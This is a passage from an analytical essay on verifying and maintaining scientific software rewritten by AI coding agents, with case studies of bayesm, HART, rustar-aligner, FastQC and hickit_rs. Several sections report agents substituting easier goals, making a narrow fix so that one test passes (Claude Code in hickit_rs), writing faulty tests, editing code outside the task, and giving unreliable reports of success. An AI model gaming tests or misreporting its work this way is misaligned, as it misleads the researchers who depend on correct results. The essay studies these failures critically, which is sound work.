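If the sampler is correct, every rank is equally likely, because the true value and the sampler's draws all come from the same posterior given the simulated data. With three draws, for example, the true value has a one-in-four chance of being the lowest, second, third or highest of the four numbers. The histogram should therefore be flat, apart from random variation.

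The shape of the histogram can also indicate the type of error. If the sampler's draws are too high, the true value is below most of them, so low ranks are too common and the histogram tilts. If the posterior is too narrow, the true value lies outside the draws too often, so the histogram is U-shaped. If the posterior is too wide, the middle ranks are too common.

For NUTS, the histogram of one covariance parameter in the hierarchical choice model was tilted. This parameter helps describe differences between people, which the comparison of population means did not cover. After the developers corrected the path calculation, the histogram was approximately flat.

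Testing one simulated dataset would not have been enough. Talts and colleagues give an example in which the true mean is 0, the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and a single measurement, also with variance 1, is 2.1. The correct posterior has a mean of 1.05 and a standard deviation of 0.71 (they give 0.5, which is the variance), so the true value is about 1.5 standard deviations from the posterior mean. A faulty program that uses 10 for both variances gets the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.24, so the true value is less than half a standard deviation away and the faulty program looks better than the correct one.

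### How much the calibration proves

Bai and Ho tested every corrected sampler this way, with 500 to 1,000 repetitions for each model, and found the ranks consistent with a flat histogram. This is much stronger evidence than agreement on means, but the test can miss small errors. With 500 ranks in 20 bars, the expected count is 25 per bar, and chance can easily produce anything from 13 to 37, so a moderate excess in one bar would not stand out. Talts and colleagues used 10,000 repetitions for most of their examples.

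The final histograms also combine all the parameters checked for each sampler, so a left tilt for one parameter could cancel a right tilt for another. Talts and colleagues avoid this by making a separate histogram for each quantity.

The choice of quantities to rank also matters, as the subtitle of Modrák and colleagues' *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) indicates. A program that ignored the data and drew from the prior would produce flat histograms for every parameter, because the true values also come from the prior. Ranking a quantity that depends on the data, such as how well the parameters fit the simulated choices, would reveal the error.

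Calibration also takes a lot of computing. Fitting 500 datasets like the camera survey, with 100,000 draws each, would take about 20 hours with the original bayesm and nine hours with the rewrite on one thread. The fits are independent, so a laboratory can spread them over many machines. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) places tests with one true value and full calibration at two ends of a spectrum, and gives the computation required as the main disadvantage of full calibration.

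Even a perfect result is an average over datasets that are plausible under the prior, so a sampler could still fail on one particular survey. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by simulating from parameter values that fit the observed data. Bai and Ho do not report such a test for the camera survey.

### HART: highly correlated but wrong

The second extension copied bayesm.HART, a separate R package by Thomas Wiemann. In the standard model, the expected coefficients change linearly with a person's characteristics. HART instead adds up the outputs of many decision trees. One tree might add 0.3 to a coefficient for customers under 30 with high incomes and subtract 0.1 for everyone else. HART adapts the older "sum-of-trees" model described by Chipman and McCulloch in *Bayesian Additive Regression Trees*.

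The developers compared the agent's first version with the original on bank survey data from the HART documentation, with 946 respondents and 14 coefficients. Across all respondents and coefficients, the two programs' predictions had a correlation of 0.991. The example focuses on the difference between two groups of customers, which the new version estimated at 1.91, compared with 2.10 in the original and 0.11 in a model without trees.

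But 11 of the 14 coefficients had average gaps above the limit of 0.25 standard deviations. The gap for Out_State, the coefficient of most interest, was 1.20. The new version was also slower, taking 50.0 seconds compared with 13.9 for the original.

The correlation can be high despite such errors because shifts and changes of scale don't affect it. If the original predicts 1, 2 and 3 and the new version predicts 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the correlation is exactly 1. Putting all 14 coefficients into one calculation can also raise the correlation. Suppose the coefficients' averages have a standard deviation of 3, while people vary around each average with a standard deviation of only 0.5. Two programs that agreed on the averages but ranked people in unrelated ways would still have a correlation of about 0.97.

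The wrong estimates came from the *shrinkage* rule. A model with many trees can easily fit noise as if it were real differences, so the prior pulls each tree's effects towards zero. In the original HART, the strength of this pull depends on the covariance matrix the model is estimating, so it adapts to each coefficient's scale. The agent replaced this with one constant, leaf_precision, for all the coefficients.

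A simplified example shows the problem. Suppose young customers differ from the average by 2 on one coefficient and 0.2 on another, with standard errors of 1 and 0.1. The model keeps a share of each difference equal to the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the squared standard error. With a prior variance of 0.25 for both coefficients, it keeps 20% of the large difference and 96% of the small one. With prior standard deviations of 2 and 0.2, which match the coefficients' scales, it keeps 80% of both.

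No single constant could make the new version match the original on every coefficient. In the developers' tests, the original explained 21.4% of the variation between people in the Out_State coefficient. The new version explained 15.2% with its default constant, 6.3% with a tighter one and 27.2% with a looser one. A value between the default and the looser one might match the original on Out_State but would still be wrong for other coefficients. Doubling the number of trees to 60 lowered the share explained to 12.9% and made the run 9.4 times as long.

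### A matrix rebuilt at every iteration

The slowdown came from a routine called draw_delta, which the agents reused from the base rewrite. It updates the link between people's characteristics and their preferences, and it rebuilt a large matrix from scratch at every iteration. The work grows with the square of the number of columns in the data on characteristics. Standard bayesm models have only a few columns, so the rebuilding had never mattered. HART expanded the data to 44 columns, which give 1,936 pairs to calculate, compared with 25 for five columns.

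The developers confirmed the cause by changing only the number of columns. A fit took 0.31 seconds with the usual five columns, 4.71 seconds with HART's 44 and 21.1 seconds with 94. The routine now calculates the unchanging parts once, before the iterations begin, which reduces the 44-column time to 0.56 seconds. In the bank comparison, the new version went from 3.6 times slower than the original HART to 2.6 times faster.

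The corrected code also ties the shrinkage to the covariance matrix again. As evidence, the developers report that changing the old constant no longer affects the share of variation explained. This shows the program has stopped using the constant, but not that its estimates match the original's. The case study doesn't give the corrected share to compare with 21.4%, or the number of coefficients still outside the limit.

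### A complete reference and an incomplete one

Li and colleagues attribute the base rewrite's better record to its more complete reference, since the agent could run each new function and the original on the same inputs. For the extensions, the reference outputs "did not fully specify the coding decisions". That fits HMC well, because the standard sampler shows roughly what the posterior should look like, but not how to scale the steps or build a path.

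It fits HART less well, because an original package existed and the agents could have followed its shrinkage rule. They simplified the rule anyway, and comparing their coefficients with the original's revealed the error.

The developers also tested the extensions more thoroughly than the base rewrite. The evidence for the base rewrite is mainly agreement on means and a repeat of published results. Agreement on means can miss errors, since four of the five functions with faulty new samplers also passed the rule on means. The case study reports calibration for the corrected samplers but doesn't mention it for the standard ones in the base rewrite. Those are translations of established code, so a serious error is less likely, but a bias in one of their covariance parameters could have gone unnoticed.

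## Which checks caught which errors

The faulty bayesm samplers mostly passed a comparison of means, and only simulation-based calibration revealed one of the errors. In the other projects too, the errors a group found depended on the tests it chose. The table lists the main tests, with an error each one caught and one it would probably miss.

| Program | Acceptance test | Who wrote it | Error it caught | Error it would miss |
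|---|---|---|---|---|
| HI.SIM | Byte-identical output on four workloads | The agent | A miscalculated buffer for reads with many insertions | A fault that needs an error model built from real reads |
| cyvcf2 | Existing test suite | People, before the project | None reported | A build that can't open files over the internet |
| RustQC | Output files compared with those of the original tools | Ewels | Small differences in numbers and formatting | A fault that appears only in an untested organism |
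| rustar-aligner | Five fields of each alignment compared with STAR's | Ferguson's group | `>=` in place of `>` | Wrong quality scores in BAM files |
| MHCflurry | 315 predictions within a tolerance | The developers | Small shifts in predictions | A mistake in the training code |
| bayesm | Means within 0.25 standard deviations | Bai and Ho | HART's wrong shrinkage | A posterior that is too narrow |
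| bayesm samplers | Simulation-based calibration | Bai and Ho | The wrong path in NUTS | A small bias |
| hifiasm | Read order and running time on held-out data | Shringarpure | Speed gains that vanished on larger data | Wrong letters in the assembly |
| HelixForge | Same-seed comparisons and review by geneticists | The MinosAI group, with agents | Mutation patterns that looked artificial | Reads that an aligner would place elsewhere |
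| svb | Exchange of data with another library, and code reading | Ferguson | Simplified methods that were wrong | A rare case the reader overlooks |
| kuva | A person looks at every plot | Ferguson | Overlapping labels | A small change among 900 images |

The MinosAI group chose HelixForge's criteria, but agents wrote much of the test code that applied them. Gene Myers, who also contributed to the HI.SIM project, suggested the read-order measure for hifiasm.

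### Strength and cost

Checking that outputs are byte-identical is the strictest test for any given input. It also takes the least work to design, because nobody has to choose which quantities to compare or how much they may differ, as they would for a tolerance. A check on a proxy, such as hifiasm's read order, can miss even a large error if the error doesn't affect the proxy.

Calibration on known answers is harder to rank. It can test a method when there is no older program to compare it with, but it needs hundreds of fits per model and can still miss a small bias. Human inspection takes the most work over time because a person has to repeat it before every release, but no automated test in the eight projects could check whether a plot was readable.

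Strict comparisons assume that the old program is right, a weakness that calibration avoids. For example, STAR reports an improbable yeast intron of 607,000 letters, and a parity test counts rustar-aligner as correct for reproducing it. Simulated reads with known positions, or a person who knows how short yeast introns are, would show that the alignment is probably wrong.

### Why a test covers only what it exercises

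A test reveals an error only if its data reach the faulty code, the fault changes the result for those data, and the test looks at the part of the output that changed. Each condition failed in at least one project:

- HI.SIM's benchmarks never used an error model built from real reads.
- Most yeast reads gave the same result despite rustar-aligner's `>=` errors.
- The comparison with STAR left out the quality scores.

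The number of test cases is a poor measure of how much a test covers. MHCflurry supports about 14,000 alleles, and there are 512 billion (20^9) possible peptides of nine amino acids. The developers tested 315 of the roughly 7 quadrillion combinations. But a neural network does nearly the same arithmetic for every input, so a wrong padding rule would affect most predictions.

An aligner runs different code for different reads. A read that matches only one place in the genome, without a gap, doesn't exercise the code that scores introns or chooses between equally good positions. The 10,000 yeast reads may therefore have exercised a smaller share of rustar-aligner's code than the 315 combinations did of MHCflurry's prediction code.

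### Five kinds of error

In *silent numerical drift*, the program runs without crashing but its numbers are slightly wrong, as with MHCflurry's padding and RustQC's small differences. The numbers look normal, so a group needs to compare them with something outside the new code.

*Skipped cases* are inputs or options that the agent didn't handle, such as HelixForge's overlapping edits and the unsupported settings in RustQC. The MinosAI group found that agents tended to bypass difficult cases unless the instructions named them in advance. Real data were so useful partly because they can include cases that nobody thought to name.

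Sometimes the agent *replaced the goal with an easier one*. It proposed fewer correction rounds for hifiasm, simplified svb's methods and gave HART a single shrinkage constant. An agent that does this can still pass its own tests if they check only the easier goal.

*Faulty tests* can accept wrong code, as Svb's invalid tests did, or reject correct code, as HelixForge's strand audit did. A group can check for both problems by confirming that a test passes on a version known to be correct and fails on a copy with a deliberate mistake. Li and colleagues conclude that people need to review the test harness as well as the program, partly because agents often help write both.

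*Effort in the wrong place* doesn't make the output wrong, so correctness tests can't detect it. Profiling results solved the problem for hifiasm, but in bayesm a person had to redirect the agent. The MinosAI group found that broad instructions led agents to change code outside the task, which was risky because HelixForge's results depend on the exact order in which it draws random numbers.

### Three failure modes in hickit_rs

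Zhou-Geng Xu and Qin describe similar failures in their 2026 perspective on using language models to write Rust. Their main example is hickit_rs, a program for Hi-C data, which record pairs of positions that lie close together in the folded genome. It replaces scripts in Bash and AWK, two languages for short text-processing jobs, and handles 100 million pairs in about 30 seconds instead of 250. They saw the same failures in two later rewrites.

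They call the first one *layer misidentification*. A gzip file can consist of several compressed pieces, and the program's decoder stopped after the first without reporting an error. In the gzip variant that genomics software often uses, a piece holds at most 64 kilobytes of text, which may be only about a thousand lines of a file with millions. The number of records was far too low, so the agent kept changing the parser, the code that interprets each line. But the parser was correct, and the fault was in the decompression step before it.

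The article's advice for this problem repeats its advice for a different one, apparently by mistake. Tracing a missing record through each step, as Ferguson's group did with reads in STAR, would probably have found the fault.

*Semantic drift* occurs when a translation keeps the structure of a script but loses small conventions of the original language. AWK's line counter, for example, includes blank lines. If a file contains the values 90, 100 and 110 and one blank line, an AWK script that divides the sum by the line count returns 75. A Rust version that skips blank lines returns 100.

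Xu and Qin recommend saving the old script's output on real and unusual files and requiring the new program to match it. In this example, that test would force the Rust version to return 75, although the true average is 100. Users may or may not want the old behaviour preserved.

In *goal substitution*, the agent makes a particular test pass without solving the general problem. While working on hickit_rs, Claude Code found a narrow fix that satisfied one test on one input file, and its visible reasoning showed this. All the tests passed, but the program failed on a different sample. Xu and Qin advise adding an input from another real dataset at every iteration and watching the model's reasoning for phrases such as "to satisfy this test". The rustar-aligner group could have added such inputs by keeping STAR as a fixed reference and changing the reads.

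These categories overlap with the errors in the eight projects. Semantic drift covers both numerical drift and skipped cases, and goal substitution matches the replacement of a goal with an easier one. Layer misidentification resembles what HelixForge's agents did when they changed the GPU code to fix a fault in the audit. Xu and Qin don't have separate categories for faulty tests or misplaced effort.

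Xu and Qin attribute all three failures to language models matching patterns in text without reasoning about the layers underneath. This explanation fits the gzip error well but not RustQC, where the agent nearly always noticed the differences but applied too low a standard and called them acceptable. They also draw on only three of their own projects and don't report how often each failure occurred.

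### Is human verification the bottleneck?

Li and colleagues conclude that verification is now the bottleneck and that people put most of their effort into it, and into decisions about the work, in every project except HI.SIM. The evidence for this is good. In the other seven projects, people set the tests or judged the results, and agents' own reports of success were unreliable. RustQC's beta took a weekend, but matching the original tools took another month, so even if the agent had written the beta instantly, the project would have finished only about 6% sooner.

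That month included human checking, but the agents were also finding and correcting mistakes in the code. No group recorded how many hours people spent on verification, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates of human effort rely largely on contributors' judgement. The RustQC timeline shows that getting the details right took much longer than the first draft, but not how much of that work only a person could have done.

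HI.SIM is the clearest counterexample, since the agent wrote the benchmarks and checks as well as the code. But the agent had an unusually easy standard, because any difference from the old output was an error. The case study doesn't make clear whether Ho's prompt required identical output or the agent chose that standard itself.

The bayesm port is weaker evidence against the claim. People spent less than five hours prompting and guiding the model, but that may not include the time spent designing and judging the later comparisons. The tests of the port were also weaker than those of the extensions, so people may have saved some of the time by checking less.

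Newer models also needed less help. Feldman and Ewels both failed with the agents of 2025 and succeeded in 2026. Bai and Ho expect that GPT-5.6 Sol would need far less intervention than GPT-5.2 did, because newer models can stay on task for hundreds of hours, but they didn't repeat the port to test this. Their prediction mainly concerns misplaced effort, which is a different problem from judging whether a result is correct.

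Both sides have a stronger case if running checks is treated as a separate task from deciding what counts as correct. Agents already ran many of the checks in these projects, and better models will probably write more of them and could also suggest better standards. Simulation-based calibration was published long before the bayesm project, so a model could have recommended it before anyone found an error.

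Other decisions depend on what users need. Researchers in a long-running study may need rustar-aligner to keep STAR's mistakes, while those starting a new one may want them corrected. A difference of 0.25 standard deviations may be harmless in a summary of customer preferences but too large for setting prices. An agent can explain these trade-offs, but a test can't settle them until someone decides which use matters. The evidence that humans are the bottleneck is therefore stronger for choosing the standard than for checking whether the code meets it.

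### Proof instead of testing

*Formal verification* could replace some tests with mathematical proof. Someone writes a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or model then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker checks each step. The proof covers every input included in the specification, rather than only the inputs a test runs.

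Writing such proofs used to take experts years. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models suit this work because their mistakes do little harm. If a model's proof contains a false step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem applied this approach on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026), the libraries came from Google's OSS-Fuzz project and the proofs run to 180 million lines.

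OSS-Fuzz tests software by *fuzzing*, or running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) explains that the project automatically turned existing fuzz tests into specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the program fail. A program with 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. In the process, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

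EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs for these libraries cover 239 fuzz-test entry points, running in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. The proofs show that the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, but not that it returns the right answer.

A proof can also show that the answer is correct if there is a precise description of what the answer should be. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the written standard for its format.

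Several specialists warn against expecting too much from such proofs. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that a proof covers only its own specification and model, and that writing these is becoming the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. They write for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of work. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026) explains that TLA+, a language for describing system designs, can't express some properties. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but notes that people use "formally verified" to mean very different things.

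Anthropic's project partly avoided the problem of writing specifications, because "never crashes" means much the same for every library. Specifications for scientific software usually need to be more specific.

### What a proof would settle for a scientific tool

A proof like Anthropic's could rule out some of the errors in the eight projects. It would expose a miscalculated buffer in HI.SIM or a fixed-size array in hifiasm if either could make the program write outside its memory. It would also suit svb, whose decoders must return an error on damaged files instead of crashing. But a 10-gigabyte BAM file is more than 150 times the size of the largest input in Anthropic's proofs, so a proof for an assembler or aligner would need a higher size limit.

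A group could use the published specifications of the BAM and VCF formats to prove that a program reads those files correctly. STAR's exact behaviour has no comparable specification, so the rustar-aligner group would have to prove that its program gives the same output as STAR for every input. For HI.SIM, an attempt at such a proof might fail, because multiplying by a reciprocal can round differently from dividing. The failed attempt would still be useful if it identified inputs on which the old and new versions disagree.

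A badly chosen specification could let a known error through. If svb's compression and decompression code both left out zigzag coding, a proof that decompression restores the original numbers would still succeed, just as a round-trip test would. To catch this error, the specification would also have to state how the format stores each number.

The two bayesm sampling errors show a similar limit. A correct sampler has to leave the posterior unchanged, meaning that if its current values follow the posterior distribution, the next ones do too. Trying to prove this property would have exposed the wrong path in NUTS. But the inverted scale could have passed, because it only made the sampler slow. Catching it would require proving a separate statement about speed, which is much harder to write for real data. Proofs about samplers also usually assume exact arithmetic and truly random numbers, which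 computers don't provide.

Proofs about code cannot answer every scientific question. A proof could show that MHCflurry's PyTorch version calculates the same function as the TensorFlow version, within a stated rounding error, but finding out whether a cell displays the predicted peptide requires a laboratory experiment.

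## Who maintains a rewrite

A rewrite that passes all its tests still needs a maintainer, someone responsible for its bugs, releases and compatibility. Coding agents have shortened the writing much more than the maintenance. RustQC's beta took a weekend. In the same month, according to Ewels, Rob Patro of the University of Maryland ported two C++ programs to Rust in under four days and matched their output completely. But laboratories keep such programs for a long time. Most of the tools RustQC replaces have been in the nf-core pipeline since 2016.

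Li and colleagues warn that rewrites that are easy to produce could divide users among programs that look alike. Each version would then get fewer bug reports and less attention from experts, and perhaps nobody would test any of them well enough for real work.

### FastQC and its Rust versions

FastQC checks raw reads before alignment for problems such as low quality scores, leftover adapters and duplicate sequences. Simon Andrews of the Babraham Institute wrote it in Java, and Ewels used Claude Code to write a Rust version. With one thread, the Rust version processed a 7.3-gigabyte file in 3 minutes and 13 seconds, compared with 9 minutes and 46 seconds for the original, according to FastQC-Rust's *FastQC, rewritten in Rust*. It also used 28 megabytes of memory instead of 444.

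Andrews did not want a Rust program to replace the official FastQC, and Ewels respected this. On the rewrite's home page, Ewels advises users, "You should probably use the official Java version, not this one." He tries improvements in Rust, then offers them to Andrews for the Java version. If this works, only developers who want to build FastQC into other Rust programs will still need the rewrite.

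Li and colleagues report that Ewels has since achieved the same threefold speed-up in Java, so most of the gain did not depend on Rust. Improving the original software also lets existing users get the faster code through an ordinary update, as in the cyvcf2 and MHCflurry projects.

It is less clear whether FastQC's users have the faster code yet. FastQC-Rust's *Keeping pace with upstream* lists one contribution that Andrews has merged, a bundled font that makes the charts look the same on every computer. It lists the code that makes FastQC two to three times as fast as still awaiting clean-up. That list may be older than the field report, but neither source names a FastQC release with the improvement. In FastQC-Rust's own benchmarks, the Rust version was 2.5 to 3 times as fast as the Java version on text files of short reads but only 1.6 times as fast on BAM files, because the Java version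 uses a BAM library that developers have optimised for years.

Until the rewrite becomes redundant, Ewels has to keep it consistent with the original. An automated job checks every night for a new release of the Java version and opens an issue when it finds one. Every change to the Rust code is also run against 18 test cases, and the text output must be byte-identical to FastQC's.

Several other people have written Rust versions of FastQC, including RastQC, from Kuan-lin Huang's laboratory, another from Johan Henriksson's laboratory, and *kira-qc* (2026). Agents have made this duplication much easier, but they did not start it, since *fastqc-rs* (2021), a Rust tool inspired by FastQC, is older than the coding agents in the field report.

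Kira-qc's developer offers it as a drop-in replacement for FastQC on short reads, but some of its statistics, including duplication, are approximate by design. FastQC warns about a sample if more than 20% of its sequences are duplicates. If one program estimates 19% and the other 21%, whether the sample gets a warning depends on which program the laboratory uses. FastQC's own figure is also an estimate, so Kira-qc's may be just as good, but switching programs halfway through a study causes the same problem as switching aligners.

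### Trim Galore and STAR

Trim Galore removes adapters and poor-quality ends from reads. Its author, Felix Krueger, led the Rust rewrite and released it as version 2 of the same program, so users don't have to choose between two projects. Li and colleagues report that the new version is seven times as fast. Trim Galore's *Migrating from v0.6.x* guarantees byte-identical output for the core options and describes the exceptions. One is an adapter made of a single repeated letter, such as A. If a read ends in AAAAAAAA, the adapter could start at several positions with the same score, and the two versions may choose different ones.

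The rewrite of Trim Galore changed who maintains its trimming code. The old version was a Perl script that ran another program, Cutadapt, to do the trimming. If Cutadapt's developers fixed a trimming bug, users could get the fix by updating Cutadapt. The new version does the trimming itself, so Krueger has to notice the fix and port it. Trim Galore's reports also no longer list the Cutadapt version, which makes the work of Cutadapt's developers less visible.

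Version 2 of Trim Galore also includes Ewels's Rust FastQC, so laboratories may run the rewrite even though Ewels recommends the Java version. Krueger co-owns the package, *fastqc-rust*, and that should help the two projects stay compatible. But Ewels can't simply retire the rewrite once the Java version catches up, because Trim Galore depends on it.

STAR had no active maintainer to merge a rewrite, so Ferguson's group gave rustar-aligner to scverse, a consortium that develops software for single-cell data. The nf-core community tests it in the RNA pipeline. The group has also asked Alexander Dobin, STAR's author, to be an adviser. Several contributors have become maintainers since rustar-aligner came close to matching STAR, so it no longer depends on one person.

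A project with a shared home still needs money and volunteers. The Build's *You never actually own a project* describes what happened to pgBackRest, a widely used backup program for the PostgreSQL database. In April 2026 its maintainer, David Steele, announced that he would archive it, because another company had bought his sponsor and the funding had ended. The code had not become outdated, and rewriting it would not have replaced the funding. A group of new sponsors then came forward.

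STAR's users may also split between versions. scverse describes the original as "unlikely to be replaced", although Li and colleagues call rustar-aligner a replacement. In *STAR Suite*, Hung and Yeung present another successor, which they developed with AI by extending the original C and C++ code instead of rewriting it. morphic-bio's *STAR Suite* lists speed-ups of 1.7 to 2.4 times for ordinary RNA samples and supports single-cell data, which rustar-aligner can't yet process.

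A laboratory can now choose between STAR and two successors, and a researcher who finds an alignment error may have to report it three times. The three programs' results could also increasingly differ, because scverse allows later versions of rustar-aligner to depart from STAR.

### The rewrites.bio principles

Ewels published a set of principles for AI-assisted rewrites, rewrites.bio, at the same time as RustQC. Five of them deal with trust and upkeep:

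- **Exact output.** A program that gives different results is a different tool and can't rely on the original's record. Users should have to switch on any change that affects results.
- **Credit.** The documentation, papers and reports should name the original authors prominently.
- **Disclosure.** Developers should state that AI wrote the code and explain how they checked it.
- **Loud failure.** If a user asks for an unsupported feature, the program should stop with an error that points to the original tool.
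- **Upkeep.** Developers should handle bug reports, repeat the comparison when the original changes, and keep the output format compatible so that users can switch back.

The last principle takes the most work to follow. RustQC reproduces tools from six software projects. If each project published two releases a year, Ewels would have to run 12 comparisons annually and investigate every difference.

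The advice on credit can also make errors harder to trace. Ewels recommends that a rewrite's results appear under the original tool's name in MultiQC's combined report, so that researchers cite the original authors. But a user who finds a wrong number there may report the bug to those authors. Showing both names would avoid this.

Agents that compare two programs often find apparent errors in the old one. Ewels asks developers to confirm each error by hand, with the original tool and clean data, before reporting it. Many volunteer maintainers already face what he calls "a firehose of AI-generated slop issues".

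The principles also include making code open source where possible, which HelixForge's developers did not do. Li and colleagues add that developers should contact the existing maintainers well before a rewrite is ready, a step missing from Ewels's post. It would have been much more awkward to talk to Andrews after months of publicity for a Rust FastQC.

In the field report, Ewels describes discussions with hundreds of comments and wide support, and says several developers now refer to the principles in their own rewrites. He doesn't describe the objections in any detail. The principles are voluntary, so they mainly help developers who already want to treat the original authors well.

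### What licences allow and require

Copyright protects the text of a program but not its algorithm, so anyone may write a new program that does the same job. But a translation of existing code is normally a *derivative work*, like a translated novel, and needs the copyright holder's permission. An open-source licence gives this permission in advance, under certain conditions. The two licences that matter most here are the permissive MIT licence and version 3 of the GNU General Public License (GPL).

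| Licence | Example | May others translate and share the code? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | STAR | Yes, including in closed products | Keep the copyright notice and the licence text |
| GPL v3 | FastQC | Yes, and they may charge for it | Keep the notices, supply the source code, and put the translation under the GPL too |

Neither licence lets the original author veto a rewrite. Andrews could not have stopped Ewels from promoting the Rust FastQC, as long as Ewels followed the GPL. Neither licence requires scientific citation either, so a developer could keep every copyright notice and still collect all the citations for someone else's method. FastQC-Rust's *Credits* goes beyond the licence with a request that researchers cite Andrews's project and not the rewrite.

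A program that combines code from several tools must meet the licence conditions of all of them. For example, samtools uses the MIT licence and preseq uses the GPL, so anyone who distributes a program with code translated from both has to put it under the GPL.

Developers who want a different licence have traditionally used a *clean-room* process. One team studies the original code and describes what it does in writing. A second team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from that description. Orland (2026), in *AI can rewrite open source code*, describes how AI complicates this process. An AI had rewritten chardet, a popular Python library, for a new version, and people disagreed about whether the result was independent work, which could have a new licence, or a derivative of the old code.

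The agents that wrote RustQC and rustar-aligner read the original source files, so neither project was a clean-room rewrite. Keeping an agent away from the files might not be enough to make it one, because the model may have seen them during training. The safest course is to keep the original licence, as rustar-aligner does with STAR's MIT licence and FastQC-Rust does with FastQC's GPL. Kira-qc uses the MIT licence, which is fine if its developer worked only from FastQC's behaviour but probably not if an agent translated the Java code. It isn't clear from the package description which happened.

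In a discussion of edgePython, a Python port of the R package edgeR, Repko (2026) also warns that a model may reproduce code it was trained on from an unrelated project whose licence requires attribution. Reviewers at pyOpenSci, which reviews scientific Python packages, expect contributors to check for this, but Repko doubts that any tool can find all the matching code and its licences. A developer can therefore follow the licence of the program being translated and still unknowingly break another.

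### For and against rewriting widely

In *The AI rewrite dilemma*, Heng Li, one of hifiasm's developers, discusses how an AI rewrite can be technically good and legally permitted but still be hard on the people who maintain the original. Others have rewritten Li's own aligner, minimap2. *Memory-safe high-performance sequence mapping with rammap* describes a Rust version with "perfect concordance" and comparable or better speed. Users lose little by switching to such a program, but the original maintainer may lose the users who report bugs and cite the work, while still having to develop the method that the copy follows.

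Henriksson argues for translating much more. Henlab's single-cell program Bascet used to bundle many other tools, including STAR, in a container, a package of programs and everything they need to run. Different operating systems and package managers kept breaking it. The laboratory used Claude and Codex to translate all of Bascet's dependencies into Rust, which cut the download from 17 gigabytes to 200 megabytes and the build time from 20 minutes to one or two.

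Bascet can now call the tools as libraries instead of starting a separate program for every cell. At one second per start, the old method took nearly 12 days just to start the programs for a million cells. Small improvements by the original maintainers could not easily have produced this gain, because it came from moving everything into a single program.

Henriksson writes that "every line of code is a liability, because someone has to maintain it". The laboratory has to maintain its translations too, porting fixes from the original tools, which other people still develop. Henriksson adds that AI-written code is so verbose that "only AI likes to read" it. If so, the laboratory will probably need agents to maintain the code as well as to write it. The approach has limits for now, since Henriksson gave up on translating BLAST, a widely used sequence-search program, after three attempts.

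Ferguson's rule is that nobody should build a tool they aren't prepared to support, with or without agents. Following it would prevent many abandoned rewrites, but a promise of support is hard to judge on release day, and researchers often change jobs. Giving rustar-aligner to scverse was a better safeguard than a promise from Ferguson alone. Henriksson could reply that the rule sets a stricter standard for rewrites than for the originals, many of which already lack a maintainer or funding.

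Other maintainers object more strongly. Philippe Ombredanne leads ScanCode, a program that identifies the licences in source code. He complains that an agent, or the people directing it, ported ScanCode to Rust, removed its copyright and licence notices, infringed its trademark, and promoted the result without contacting the project. On the blog of AboutCode, the organisation behind ScanCode, he calls such porting "a plagiarism pipeline with no attribution layer". This is one side's account, but even the permissive MIT licence requires copies to keep these notices, and open-source licences don't normally include the right to use a project's name as one's own.

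Peter Cock, a maintainer of the Python package Biopython, objected on more practical grounds to a developer's offer of faster file reading written in Rust. Cock (2025), in *A possibility for speeding up FASTA/FASTQ reading in BioPython*, replied that the maintainers have some experience with C but that requiring Rust was too much to ask. He added that even a C version might not be fast enough to justify the extra maintenance. He thanked the developer for asking first instead of just sending a large pull request.

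### What easier installation might save

Li and colleagues also estimate the value of agent-assisted maintenance. Their first estimate covers 1,000 attempts to reuse research software. They take the failure rates from the two studies of old code, assume that agents could prevent a quarter to a half of the failures, and count 70 minutes saved for each failure prevented.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
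|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,000 attempts | 276 | 560 |
| Share prevented | one quarter | one half |
| Analyses rescued | 69 | 280 |
| Time saved, at 70 minutes each | about 80 hours | about 330 hours |
| Cost of an hour's work | $75 | $150 |
| Total saving | about $6,000 | about $49,000 |

The low estimate of time saved wrongly counts only the 27.6% of tools that Mangul and colleagues' students could not install even after manual repairs. The students also spent time on the tools they managed to repair, and preventing those failures would save time too. Counting every tool that failed at first gives 571 failures in 1,000 attempts. If agents prevented a quarter to a half of them, researchers would save 167 to 333 hours, so the low estimate would double.

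The high estimate combines two unrelated measurements. Its 56% failure rate comes from R scripts, but the 70 minutes come from installing omics tools, and nobody measured how long researchers spend on a broken script.

The share prevented is an assumption and may be too high for old analysis code. In the ecology study, outdated packages were the cause for only 18% of the papers whose code failed, although an agent could probably fix some of the other faults too.

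The estimate also leaves out the cost of the repair. At $75 an hour, a saving of $6,000 would pay for 80 hours of a maintainer's time, which is plenty for many packages. With 50 attempts instead of 1,000, the saving falls to $300, or four hours. Li and colleagues' total of $0.6 million to $4.9 million for 100 packages therefore requires 1,000 attempts per package. The savings also go to users rather than to the maintainers who do the repair.

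### NumPy and the cost of review

The second estimate concerns the Python library NumPy. In 2025, its developers merged 326 pull requests with "MAINT", for maintenance, in the title. Li and colleagues assume that an agent could save two hours of a person's work on each:

326 × 2 = 652 hours

At $75 to $150 an hour, this is worth about $49,000 to $98,000 a year.

Two hours is a generous average for such changes. NumPy also uses the MAINT label for dependency updates that a program called Dependabot prepares automatically, and an agent can't save two hours of writing on those. If a third of the 326 changes were automatic, the saving would fall to about 435 hours, even if an agent saved two hours on each of the others.

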